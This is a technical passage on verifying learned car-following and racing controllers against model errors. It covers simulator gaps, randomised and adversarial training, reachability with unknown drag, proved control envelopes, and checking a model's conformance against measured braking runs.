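Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their preferred speed, s the gap to the next car and s* their preferred gap. A and δ are constants. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so a driver at or below the preferred speed never brakes. Training a network behind such drivers rarely includes an emergency stop.

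Prebet and colleagues describe their network's performance in the ordinary simulator as flawless. When they made the front car brake hard and gave the ego car the weakest brakes the specification allows, the ego car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although a collision was avoidable from every starting state.

The solver took 3.6 hours to list the network's unsafe decisions and returned 14,917 regions of counterexamples. Prebet and colleagues ran the simulator from representative points in those regions and produced 538 crashes with the usual front car and 3,593 with one that braked hard. The 538 crashes show that the ordinary simulator could also produce dangerous situations, but its random starts seldom did.

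### Errors in the simulator

Some of these failures came from the simulated car. The specification allows braking strength to vary over time, but the simulated brakes were always at full strength. From 30 m/s, a car stops in 90 m if it brakes at 5 m/s² but needs 112.5 m at 4 m/s². Training only with the stronger brakes does not teach a network to start braking early enough for the weaker ones.

This is a mild form of simulator exploitation, in which training finds behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish errors in the simulator from facts about cars and so makes use of both.

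Prebet and colleagues call the difference between the specification and the simulator the model-to-simulation gap. One example is a "brake" action that can make the car accelerate. In the networks supplied with the case study, this action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then brings the car to the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to those networks. Prebet and colleagues trained new ones that controlled the brakes directly.

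They also found 221 simulated crashes in which the ego car had made an emergency stop, although their proof had ruled out such crashes. The cause was the coarse time step the simulator used to update the cars' motion, and the crashes disappeared with a finer one. A coarse step could also hide a real crash, and training would then reward the behaviour that caused it.

Leaving out part of the car's response has a similar effect. In an earlier experiment, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cruise controller on a point-mass car, which carries out every acceleration command at once. They then tested it behind a lead car travelling at a constant 30 m/s, with three more realistic versions of the ego car:

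- With a delay of 0.2 s, it did slightly worse but still settled close to the target gap.
- With a lag of 0.5 s, the same as in the 2020 cruise-control model, it took longer to settle.
- With both, it never settled. The gap kept oscillating between 0.22 m too short and 0.73 m too long.

An oscillation of that size is uncomfortable but hardly dangerous. The result matters more as a warning about combined omissions, since the car settled with either one alone but not with both.

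### Margins that nobody can read off the weights

Stability margins are hard to calculate for a network, and two networks that look alike on paper can behave very differently on the road. The racing-car experiment measured this difference and compared proofs with real driving.

Ivanov and colleagues gave the car a constant throttle, which limited it to about 2.4 m/s, and let the network steer. The network's only inputs were distances from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures how far laser rays travel before they hit something. The full scan had 1,081 rays, but verification became too slow with more than about 40, so most of the networks used 21.

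Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve such networks, six with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DDPG and six with TD3, a later version designed to make training more stable. They used the verification tool Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. Verisig analysed the strip in 0.5 cm slices, then in thinner ones if the proof failed.

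It proved ten of the twelve networks safe. Ivanov and colleagues then drove each network ten times in a hallway where they had covered most of the reflective surfaces, and ten times in the same hallway without the covers. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is an easier test than staying 0.3 m away. Adding up their results gives:

| Result of verification | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
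|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm slices | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved with 0.2 cm slices | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In the covered hallway, 90% of the runs with proved networks were safe, compared with 95% of the runs with unproved ones, so the totals don't suggest that proved networks were safer. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless write that verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance" there. The totals do support a weaker claim, that the model was fairly accurate when the laser rays didn't reflect.

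The proofs and the test results disagreed most clearly in the unmodified hallway. One network that had been proved safe crashed in all ten runs there, and one without a proof was safe in eight, after ten safe runs in the covered hallway. The proofs were correct, but the model behind them didn't include the way a shiny surface can reflect a laser ray away, which makes the sensor report open space where there is a wall.

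The proofs may still have contained some useful information. A network that needs thinner slices usually reacts more sharply to small changes in its inputs, and the seven networks proved with 0.5 cm slices did best in the unmodified hallway. But six of the seven were trained with TD3, and TD3 networks did better in general, with 50 safe runs out of 60 compared with 22 for DDPG. The seventh, trained with DDPG, was safe in two of its ten runs. The training algorithm therefore explains the pattern at least as well as the difficulty of the proof does.

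The algorithm and network size were not enough to predict how well an individual network would perform. Three networks trained with the same DDPG settings, each with two layers of 64 neurons, had zero, two and eight safe runs in the unmodified hallway.

A better simulation would have given some warning. Ivanov and colleagues repeated their simulations for four of the networks with five rays missing near the corner, and 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the runs were safe. On the real car, the same networks had zero, four, nine and nine safe runs out of ten. The new simulations ranked the networks in nearly the right order, but the researchers had to know which fault to include.

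### The case for learned controllers

Feedback corrects many model errors in both engineered and learned controllers, and learned controllers may tolerate these errors better. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving a neural network and a model predictive controller (MPC) the same cost function and the same simple car model, with a lag of 0.1 s and no delay. The network had two layers of 64 neurons and trained for 37 minutes on a desktop computer. The MPC planned five seconds ahead.

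The MPC and the network had similar costs with a delay of 0.1 or 0.2 s added to the car. With 0.4 s, a typical value for a truck, the MPC's commands made the car oscillate and the controller's cost rose sharply, while the network still brought the car to the target gap.

They then replaced the simple car with a detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius. It included a 0.2 s delay and a limit on engine power, neither of which appeared in the simple model. The lead car followed three standard driving cycles:

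| Driving cycle | Extra cost of the MPC | Furthest below the target gap, network | Furthest below the target gap, MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 52.2% | 0.9 m | 0.6 m |
| City | 7.5% | 1.3 m | 0.8 m |
| Aggressive driving | 22.2% | 2.2 m | 1.2 m |

Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the network copes better with large model errors holds for total cost, but the MPC kept the safer distance on all three cycles. The MPC's extra cost came from jerky driving. On the highway cycle its jerk reached 13.7 m/s³, compared with 2.8 m/s³ for the network.

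Lin and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest that DDPG tolerates errors because its theory allows for random changes in the environment. A simpler explanation is that the network reacts less sharply. Such a controller tolerates more delay and produces less jerk but allows larger gap errors, which matches the pattern in the table.

The comparison is also limited because it used a plain MPC rather than one of the versions designed to tolerate model errors. It provides no evidence about unmodelled drag, because a low-level controller in the simulated Prius calculated the air drag and rolling resistance and added enough force to cancel them.

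Learned cruise controllers have also worked on a real highway. From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES project, a group of American universities, tried to smooth stop-and-go traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Several control algorithms took over from the built-in cruise control in a fleet of 100 Nissan, Toyota and Cadillac cars (INFORMS, 2023). According to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, the test followed an earlier study on a closed track.

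The learned controllers were trained in a simple simulator. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a single lane in which the first car replays speeds recorded on Interstate 24, the learned controller drives the second car, and 24 simulated human drivers follow. Those drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, as in highway-env, with random noise added to their acceleration so that traffic jams can form. But the car directly ahead of the controller replays a real driver's speeds, so training includes the braking that occurs in ordinary traffic.

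In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues report simulated fuel savings of over 15% in heavy stop-and-go traffic when 4% of the cars used the controller. The benefit remained when they added lane changes to the simulator or removed the controller's information about traffic further ahead. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro's summary of the Berkeley researchers' own account, reports that the road test showed energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars.

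That is good evidence that a controller trained in a crude simulator can be useful on a road, but much weaker evidence about safety. The savings measure how smoothly traffic flowed, and five days of morning traffic contain few emergency stops. One type of learned controller in the test also worked through the car's adaptive cruise control, so conventional software still handled part of the car's response.

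### Measuring the car and correcting the simulator

The most direct way to fix a wrong simulator is to measure the car, correct the equations and retrain the controller. An engineer could estimate the benchmark's friction constant by letting a car coast. An ordinary car coasting at 30 m/s decelerates at about 0.44 m/s², which gives a μ of about 0.001.

This assumes the equation has the right form. With μ = 0.001, the model predicts a deceleration of 0.20 m/s² at 20 m/s. An ordinary car would decelerate at about 0.25 m/s², because its rolling resistance barely changes with speed. The engineer would need measurements at two or more speeds to detect the error. The corrected simulator also describes only the car the engineer measured, with the tyres, brakes and passengers it had that day.

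Lin and colleagues retrained the controller that had trained on a point-mass car, this time in a simulator that included the delay and the lag. They also gave the network new inputs, the car's actual acceleration and the last two commands, which had not yet taken effect because of the delay. The retrained controller was close to optimal again. The researchers changed the simulator and the inputs together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Like the original controller, the 2020 cruise-control network lacks those inputs.

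Correcting the simulator should reduce performance only a little, because the controller only has to handle the real car. In this case, though, training took more computation. For the tests with a delay, Lin and colleagues doubled the number of neurons in each layer and trained for 1.5 million steps instead of a million.

### Randomising the simulated car

An engineer who can't measure the car exactly can train the network on many different cars. This is domain randomisation. For the cruise controller, the engineer could add a factor m for the strength of the brakes to the third car equation:

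g′ = −2g + 2ma − μv²

Training then has three steps:

1. Draw μ at random between 0 and 0.001 and m between 0.8 and 1.2, and keep both fixed for one run.
2. Let the network drive that car behind a braking lead car and record the total reward.
3. Repeat this for many cars, and adjust the weights to raise the average reward over all of them.

Randomising μ alone would give little protection, because added friction makes the car easier to keep safe. In the hardest start of the top speed band, raising μ from 0 to 0.001 with the same commands makes the margin almost 3 m larger after five seconds. Weak brakes make the task harder. The same start requires steady braking of about 3.2 m/s², so if the brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded braking (m = 0.8), the network has to command 4 m/s².

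A network with no memory can't identify which car it is driving, so it has to command 4 m/s² on every car. A car with normal brakes therefore brakes 25% harder than necessary and ends the five seconds with about 13 m more margin than it needs.

A network that estimates the car's properties as it drives could avoid some of this. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) takes this approach, adapting the controller with a learned summary of the car's behaviour. Its car-following task varies the car's mass, drag coefficient, engine torque, engine inertia and tyre grip, which is far more realistic than varying μ alone. In emergency braking, however, the controller has to brake before it can estimate how well the brakes work, so the estimate may arrive late.

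Domain randomisation relies on the real car lying within the chosen ranges and on those ranges covering the right kind of error. Ivanov and colleagues randomised the racing car's starting position and added noise to the distance measurements, both standard practice. But this noise changes a distance only slightly, whereas a reflected ray can make a nearby wall register as several metres of open space. Even after they could simulate the missing rays, they could not train a network that coped with them.

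Training on an average also gives little weight to rare cases. In the example above, only one car in eight has a brake factor below 0.85. A network that follows too closely in those cars can still score well on average, unless the penalty for breaking the rule is large.

Prebet and colleagues tried to fix this by making dangerous situations common. In retraining, a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each control step, so there was about an 80% chance that one would begin within ten steps. They also chose more starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. These runs were somewhat easier than the earlier ones, because the ego car always had full braking power.

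The solver still found 11,059 regions of unsafe decisions. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes with the usual front car and 8,713 with a braking one. These totals don't show that the new network was worse than the old one, because the second search covered up to five cars instead of two and neither total measures how often a crash would occur. A failure rate of up to about 0.3% is compatible with 1,000 runs without a crash, and the solver searched directly for the failures that random starts had missed.

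### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second algorithm chooses the errors. It might add a disturbance d to the ego car's acceleration command, within a limit D, and it earns a reward whenever the controller does badly. The two train in turns, so that the controller approaches

the best weights for the worst d between −D and D

and no longer optimises for the average car. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019) is an early example of using adversarial learning to move a driving controller from a simulator to real vehicles. "Zero-shot" means that the controller gets no further training after the move.

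The engineer might set D to 0.35 m/s², about the deceleration that air drag causes in an ordinary car at 30 m/s. Real drag helps the ego car brake, but the adversary can push the car forward instead. Over five seconds, the adversary can remove 5.8 m of margin, almost all of the 6.3 m available at the hardest start. To compensate, the controller must command 0.35 m/s² more braking, and it will do so even on a car with no disturbance.

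If D is too small, the real car can behave worse than anything in training, but if D is too large, no controller can keep the rule and the reward gives no useful guidance.

The method also assumes that the adversary finds the worst disturbance. The adversary is usually a learned program too, and may find only a less harmful one. Withstanding the adversary's disturbances is stronger evidence of robustness than withstanding random errors of the same size, but it doesn't prove that the controller can handle the worst case.

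### Training on sets of states

In set-based training, the training program passes a small set of speeds and gaps through the network instead of a single speed and gap, much as a verifier does. It computes the range of commands the network could issue and adjusts the weights to improve the result for the whole set. Penalising a wide range of commands, for instance, makes the network's output less sensitive to changes in speed and gap.

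Suppose the speed measurement could be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s in either direction. If a network changes its command by 4 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, this error can shift the command by up to 0.4 m/s² either way. The shift is at most 0.1 m/s² for a flatter network that changes its command by only 1 m/s² for each 1 m/s. The flatter network is also easier to verify, because small sets of states stay small from one control step to the next.

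The 2026 verification competition included a test of this effect. Sasaki and colleagues describe a simulated robot that has to drive round an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. Two networks of the same size control it, one from ordinary reinforcement learning and one from set-based training. All four tools proved the set-trained network safe:

| Tool | Set-trained network | Ordinary network |
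|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2.3 s | 412 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 s | 135 s |
| JuliaReach | 7.6 s | No proof |
| immrax | 33 s | No result listed |

CORA was 181 times as fast on the set-trained network as on the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach was only six times as fast, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the tool. It had to divide the starting states into 640 pieces for the ordinary network and only 25 for the set-trained one.

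These times measure how easy the networks are to verify, not whether set-based training helps with model errors, because nobody changed the robot and tested both networks again. A flatter network should react less to the small differences in speed and distance that a model error causes. But the sets in training describe uncertainty about the state, not about how the car responds to a command, so if the brakes are 20% weaker than in the simulator, a network can be steady and still brake too little.

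The competition report also doesn't compare how well the two networks drive. Both can complete the task, but a penalty on steepness could slow a cruise controller's response when the lead car brakes suddenly.

For the 2020 cruise controller, set-based training could help if the network's response was too steep. If the network instead had almost no margin, a flatter response wouldn't add any, and the engineer would have to train it to keep a longer gap.

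## Verifying a controller for a whole range of cars

A network can train on any number of simulated cars and still fail on one that falls between them. A proof can cover every car in a range, because a verifier already works with sets of speeds and positions and can also use a set of values for an unknown property of the car. The engineer can model that property as an unknown constant or as a disturbance that keeps changing. This choice determines which cars the proof covers and how often the verifier rejects a good controller.

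### Drag as an unknown constant

Suppose μ, the friction constant in the cruise-control model, lies somewhere between 0 and 0.0006. The upper end is six times the benchmark's value and much closer to the air drag of an ordinary car. The engineer adds μ to the equations as an extra state that never changes:

g′ = −2g + 2a − μv²,  μ′ = 0

The network doesn't receive μ as an input, but the starting set now includes every value of μ in the range. A SAFE verdict therefore covers every car in that range, including those with values nobody would think to simulate. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses the same method for the controller's command, which stays constant between updates, by treating it as a state whose rate of change is zero.

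This works well only if the verifier treats μ as a single unknown, the same for both cars and throughout the run. It can write μ as 0.0003 + 0.0003β, with β between −1 and 1, and use the same β everywhere. Because the friction term multiplies μ by v², it also needs a way to represent products of unknowns, such as polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models. A verifier that stores only ranges may combine a high μ for the lead car with a low μ for the ego car, or let μ change between steps. Its proofs are still sound, but it may reject a controller because of behaviour that no car in the range has.

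*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that dividing the starting set into smaller intervals gives tighter bounds. With μ as a state, an engineer can also divide its range to find which values cause problems. The 2020 controller already failed at μ = 0.0001, so the values worth checking are below that.

### Drag as a changing disturbance

The alternative is to replace the friction term with a disturbance w that can take any value within fixed limits at any moment:

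g′ = −2g + 2(a − w),  0 ≤ w ≤ 0.27 m/s²

The limit is 0.27, which is the effect of μ = 0.0006 at 30 m/s (0.0006 × 30² / 2). At each step, the verifier enlarges the set of states to cover every effect w could have during that step.

These equations are linear again, so star sets can handle them. Besides drag, the disturbance could be a headwind, a sticking brake, an uphill slope of nearly 3%, or a mixture of these, as long as the total stays within the limit.

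The disadvantage is that w can slow the lead car without slowing the ego car. If this continues for five seconds, the gap shrinks by 10.25 × 0.27, or about 2.8 m. Real drag would slow both cars and increase the margin. For the hardest start in the top speed band of the 2020 experiment, the same commands with μ = 0.0006 would leave about 1.7 m more margin than without friction.

The table compares four descriptions of the uncertainty for that start. It gives the worst change in the safety margin after five seconds, relative to the friction-free model, if the controller's commands stay the same:

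| Description | Worst change in margin |
|---|---|
| One unknown μ for both cars | None (at μ = 0) |
| A separate unknown μ for each car | −1.7 m |
| Changing disturbance, 0 to 0.27 m/s² on each car | −2.8 m |
| Changing disturbance, −0.27 to 0.27 m/s² on each car | −7.2 m |

The third row is about 1 m worse than the second because its limit stays at 0.27 m/s² even after the lead car has slowed and its drag has fallen. The last row also allows for effects that push a car forward, such as a tailwind or a downhill slope. A controller that reacts to the shrinking gap could recover some of these losses.

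Suppose a controller always finishes with 2 m to spare when both cars have the same constant μ. A verifier that treats μ as an unknown constant could prove the controller safe. A verifier that uses the changing disturbance w may find a series of values that breaks the rule. If drag is the only effect missing from the model, this is a false alarm. To pass anyway, the controller would have to brake about 0.05 m/s² harder for the full five seconds to recover the missing 0.8 m.

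But if the lead car is a van with a roof rack and the ego car is a low saloon, the cars have different drag. A proof that assumes one μ for both doesn't apply to them, and some of the "false" alarms are real. Wider limits cover more road situations, but fewer controllers pass, and eventually none do. Choosing the limits therefore requires a judgement about which cars and conditions matter, which verification can't provide.

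### Control envelopes

A reachability analysis that covers a range of cars still covers only a fixed number of steps. A proof in symbolic logic can cover a range of cars with no time limit, because it can use variables for the car's properties and an invariant instead of a fixed number of steps.

Such a proof usually concerns a control envelope, a description of all the actions that keep a model safe. A cruise-control envelope defines which accelerations are safe at the current speeds and distance. The controller chooses among them, and the proof covers any controller that stays within the envelope.

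Differential dynamic logic is a language for writing and proving such envelopes. The model is a short program in which the controller picks any permitted acceleration, the cars move according to their differential equations until the next decision, and the two steps repeat. The statement to prove has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that safety must hold after every possible run. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof.

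Vakili, Singh and colleagues, in *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved an envelope in which the lead car may brake at any time. The ego car must brake fully whenever the gap is no more than

(v_ego² − v_lead²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_ego)

where B is the strongest braking of both cars, A their strongest acceleration and ε the longest delay before the ego car reacts. The first part is the extra distance the ego car needs to stop if both cars brake fully. The second covers the delay, during which the ego car might still be accelerating.

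With B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need a gap of about 4.2 m. If the lead car is travelling at only 20 m/s, they need 54 m. The envelope prevents collisions, which is a different requirement from the safe-distance rule in the 2020 experiment, which requires 52 m in both cases.

Vakili and colleagues kept A, B and ε as letters, so the proof holds for any positive values, but it assumes both cars have equally strong brakes. Prebet and colleagues dropped this assumption for their highway model. In that model, the ego car's braking strength can vary during the drive between a minimum and a maximum, its reaction time can vary up to a limit, and the other car can have any acceleration it is capable of.

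This wider coverage requires longer gaps between cars. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and the lead car may brake at up to 5 m/s². If the ego car is guaranteed only 4 m/s², it needs 22.5 m more to stop, so the gap must be at least that plus a car length, before any allowance for reaction time. If the weakest brakes in the range manage only 3 m/s², the minimum is 60 m plus a car length. That is more than the safe-distance rule requires, and it applies even when the brakes work perfectly, because the controller can't assume they will.

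An envelope can also be too narrow for a sensible controller. In an early version of their detailed design, Vakili and colleagues required the ego car to slow down whenever it was following a slower car. In simulation, their controller briefly kept accelerating after the lead car slowed, because it responded partly to accumulated past errors. They widened the envelope to permit this and proved that the wider envelope was also safe.

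Software can help find envelopes. *CESAR* (2023) describes a method that fills the blanks in a model with the conditions under which each action is safe. For a train that has to stop before a certain point, braking is always safe, and the method works out how far from that point the train must be to accelerate safely. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) asks a language model for a safe strategy that will later be translated into formal constraints. The prompt allows the language model to assume special starting conditions if it states them.

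### From an envelope to a condition on the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method called VerSAILLE that transfers an envelope's proof to a neural network:

1. Prove the envelope safe, and keep the invariant from the proof.
2. Convert the envelope into a formula about a single decision. The formula is true only if the envelope permits that command in that state.
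3. Search the invariant for a state in which the network's command makes the formula false.
4. If there is no such state, the network is safe with this plant model for any length of time.

The last step is the usual invariant argument. While the car is inside the invariant, the envelope permits every command the network can issue, and the envelope's proof guarantees that any such command keeps the car inside.

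The car equations are used only in the proof of the envelope. The search involves only the network, so an engineer who retrains the network repeats only the search. The method also avoids one of the puzzles of the 2020 experiment, where friction may have sent the car into states in which the network reacted differently. VerSAILLE checks the network in every state of the invariant, whether or not a predicted trajectory passes through it, so a slightly different car can't reach an unchecked state unless it leaves the invariant.

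The search is harder than ordinary network verification because braking distances contain squared speeds, and most network verifiers handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclosed the curved boundaries between straight lines, ran an existing verifier on the resulting pieces, and then tested each apparent counterexample against the original condition. This test involves only a few variables because a ReLU network is linear within each region. The method removes all false counterexamples and, given enough time, always reaches a definite answer.

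### Results for cruise control

The cruise-control example in the 2024 paper has two inputs, the gap and the relative speed. Its invariant contains every state in which emergency braking can still prevent a collision. If the ego car is closing on the lead car at speed c, the gap must be positive and at least c²/(2B).

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. They searched gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. Each search took between 47 seconds and five minutes, depending on the network and how closely the straight lines followed the curves.

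About 3% of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe actions, and some of these caused crashes in simulation. One crash followed an unsafe action at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. Emergency braking would have needed a gap of only 3.1 with the paper's value of B = 100.

They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the only region without a proof had a gap below 0.08 and a relative speed between −2 (closing) and 0.1. They suggest a backup controller that brakes hard there. Everywhere else, the network is provably safe for a trip of any length.

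The paper compares this with tools that follow the closed loop step by step. On 0.009% of the states that the new method covered, NNV took almost 12 minutes to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and three other tools reached no verdict. The new method covered the whole range in about two minutes. The comparison shows that repeating the older tools' analysis is a poor substitute for an invariant, though it is somewhat unfair to those tools, which are built to follow small sets of starting states for a limited time.

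In another test, Teuber and colleagues used NNV to check whether the car could leave the invariant. They had to exclude states near its curved edge, where a wrong command was most likely to be dangerous, and with one choice of settings the unsafe network then passed.

The 2024 proof has no time limit, which is an advantage over the five-second proofs, but its model is much simpler. The lead car drives at constant speed, there is no drag, and the ego car carries out each command immediately. The constant lead speed is the most serious simplification. In the 2020 experiment the lead car brakes at 5 m/s² from the start, so the 2024 proof doesn't cover any part of that test. The missing drag probably matters least, because here it would only slow the ego car.

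If the distances are in metres, B is 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, and no road car can brake that hard. The envelope's proof works for any positive B, but the search used this value. An engineer with a real car would have to repeat the search with a realistic B, and the network might not pass.

The paper also includes an airship that must steer in changing winds, where the envelope allows any wind within a limit. A network trained with random winds performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the input space. Certain unlikely sequences of wind could make it fail, and these had seldom occurred in the random training runs.

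### Proved envelopes that fail under tiny errors

A proof that covers every possible braking strength may still assume that the car brakes exactly as hard as the controller commands. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) found in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that some envelopes proved safe become unsafe with any error, however small, in sensing, actuation or arithmetic.

Their simplest example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. At each decision, it may choose any speed that won't take it past the wall before the next decision. This is provably safe, because the robot can always choose zero. But if its actual speed can differ from the commanded speed by 1 mm/s, a robot that has commanded zero may still creep forwards at 1 mm/s and hit a wall 1 cm away after 10 seconds. Stopping earlier only postpones the collision, because the robot can't back away.

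The repair is to let the robot reverse. If the error is at most δ and the robot decides every T seconds, it must choose a speed v such that

distance − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

Close to the wall, this forces it to command a small reverse speed, which cancels the worst possible creep.

Teuber and colleagues define robustness as a game. The controller picks an action that the envelope permits, and an opponent then picks the worst errors within the limit. An envelope is robust if the controller can always win. A proof might therefore fail because of the network, or because the envelope leaves no winning action, in which case no network can pass.

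The cruise-control envelope from 2024 failed this test. It lets the ego car get so close to the lead car that only braking at exactly B avoids a collision. With a closing speed of 20 m/s and B = 5 m/s², the smallest gap the invariant allows is 40 m. A car that brakes from that gap at 4.99 m/s², 0.2% below B, needs 40.08 m and hits the lead car.

Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope so that it no longer relied on exact full braking, and proved the new version safe and robust. They then verified a network with 256 neurons for acceleration errors of up to 1.0. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with about two minutes when they assumed no errors.

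They wanted the error limit mainly for rounding. A cheap chip stores numbers with few digits, and the limit determines how few are enough. But the proof applies to any error within the limit, whatever its cause, so the same allowance could cover drag of 0.27 m/s². Teuber and colleagues allowed the rounded network to deviate by the full 1.0, which leaves no room for physical errors such as drag. An engineer would have to divide the allowance between rounding, braking errors and drag.

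### Safe sets for particular cars

A computer can also calculate an invariant numerically, without a symbolic proof. In *Code-Level Safety Verification for Automated Driving*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2024) did this for cruise control. They used a linear model of two cars to compute a controlled invariant set, in which every state has at least one command that keeps the car in the set. They then checked whether the controller issues such a command in every state of the set. As with VerSAILLE, checking one step is enough, and the result has no time limit.

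They checked the software itself rather than a mathematical description of it, which can also expose programming errors. Of four controllers, only a model predictive controller passed with every set they computed. A simple proportional controller, the Intelligent Driver Model and a small neural network each failed at least once. In every failure, the lead car braked as hard as it could and the ego car, already fairly close, didn't brake enough. The model predictive controller had been designed with the same car model and limits as the check, so its success was unsurprising.

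This first version assumed perfect sensors and a car that delivers exactly the commanded acceleration. Nenchev (2025), in *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, extended it to manufacturers that install the same software in different cars. Each car gets its own model and its own safe set:

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the commanded acceleration delivered | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
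| Largest disturbance to the acceleration | 0.005 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² |
| Sensor range | 220 m | 200 m | 200 m |

The safe set must work for every disturbance within the limit and for any acceleration of the lead car between −1 and 0.5 m/s². The model represents a delay by adding states for the commands that the car has received but not yet carried out. Nenchev checked a model predictive controller and a neural network, and each check took minutes per car.

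The model is more realistic than the 2020 benchmark about delays but less demanding about drag and braking. Its largest disturbance, 0.02 m/s², is less than half the benchmark's friction term, because Nenchev assumes that a lower-level controller cancels drag and rolling resistance almost completely. If the cancellation is slightly off, the model may not cover the car. The lead car also brakes at no more than 1 m/s², a fifth of the rate in the 2020 experiment.

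Proofs for three specific cars don't cover a fourth. That may be acceptable to a manufacturer with a known list of models, which can run the check again for each new one. A symbolic envelope or a range of parameters is a better fit for cars whose brakes wear and whose loads change. The symbolic proof takes more skill to produce, but it also covers the motion between decisions, whereas the check on Nenchev's linear model covers the state only once per control period.

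### Effects outside the equations

An interval for μ accounts only for variation in drag. A bounded disturbance can account for effects that nobody has identified, but only if they act like a small extra acceleration.

Many important effects don't fit within the disturbance limit of 0.27 m/s². Suppose the network commands 3.2 m/s² of braking and the brakes respond 0.2 s late. Until they respond, the error is 3.2 m/s², about 12 times the limit. On a wet patch where the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s², the error is 1.2 m/s² and lasts until the car reaches dry road. An engineer could raise the limit to 3.2 m/s² to include both cases, but the disturbance could then cancel the braking completely for all five seconds, and no controller would pass. The equations therefore have to represent delay explicitly, as Nenchev's model does, and also the limit on grip.

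Other effects do not act through the acceleration. If a third car cuts in, the gap can drop instantly from 60 m to 20 m, but the equations let it change only as fast as the two cars' speeds differ. If the radar follows a car in the next lane, the network responds appropriately to the measured distance, but that is not the distance to the car ahead. No value of μ or limit on w includes either event, so a SAFE verdict for the whole range does not cover them and stays correct even if they happen.

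## Checking the model against the real car, before and during driving

Only measurements can show whether a real car behaves like one of the cars a proof covers. Engineers can compare recorded drives with the model before releasing a car, and onboard software can repeat the comparison many times a second while the car drives.

### Conformance

A model conforms to a car if it allows every behaviour of the car. Safety proofs need only a weak form of this, reachset conformance. It requires that, at every moment, the car's measured outputs, such as its speed and the gap ahead, lie in the model's reachable set for the same starting state and commands. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace the idea to work by Althoff and Dolan in 2012.

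The condition is weak because it applies to each moment separately, so the model doesn't have to contain any one trajectory that matches a whole drive. The condition is enough for the safe-distance rule, which also concerns one moment at a time, but it would not be enough for a rule such as "if the gap becomes too short, restore it within three seconds".

To make a model conform, an engineer can adjust its disturbance limits:

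1. Drive the car many times, and record the starting state, the commands and the measurements.
2. For each run, compute the model's reachable set from the same start and commands.
3. If a measurement lies outside the set, enlarge the disturbance limits until it is inside.
4. Of all the limits that contain every measurement, choose those that give the smallest reachable sets.
5. Repeat the safety proof with the new limits.

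Without step 4, an engineer could choose a disturbance so large that the reachable set would contain every measurement but every proof would fail. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) adds up the size of the reachable set over all the runs and minimises the total. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, do this with a linear program, which took 2.6 seconds for 1,000 short simulated runs of a water-tank system.

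### An example with six braking runs

Suppose an engineer commands a steady 3 m/s² of braking on a test track and measures the deceleration as the car passes 25 m/s, when the lag has mostly died away. The friction-free model predicts 3 m/s². To explain the difference, the engineer adds a disturbance w to the command, with positive values slowing the car. The figures are invented but realistic for an ordinary car:

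| Run | Measured deceleration (m/s²) | w for this run | Range of w so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 3.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| 4, headwind | 3.44 | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 5, tailwind | 3.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
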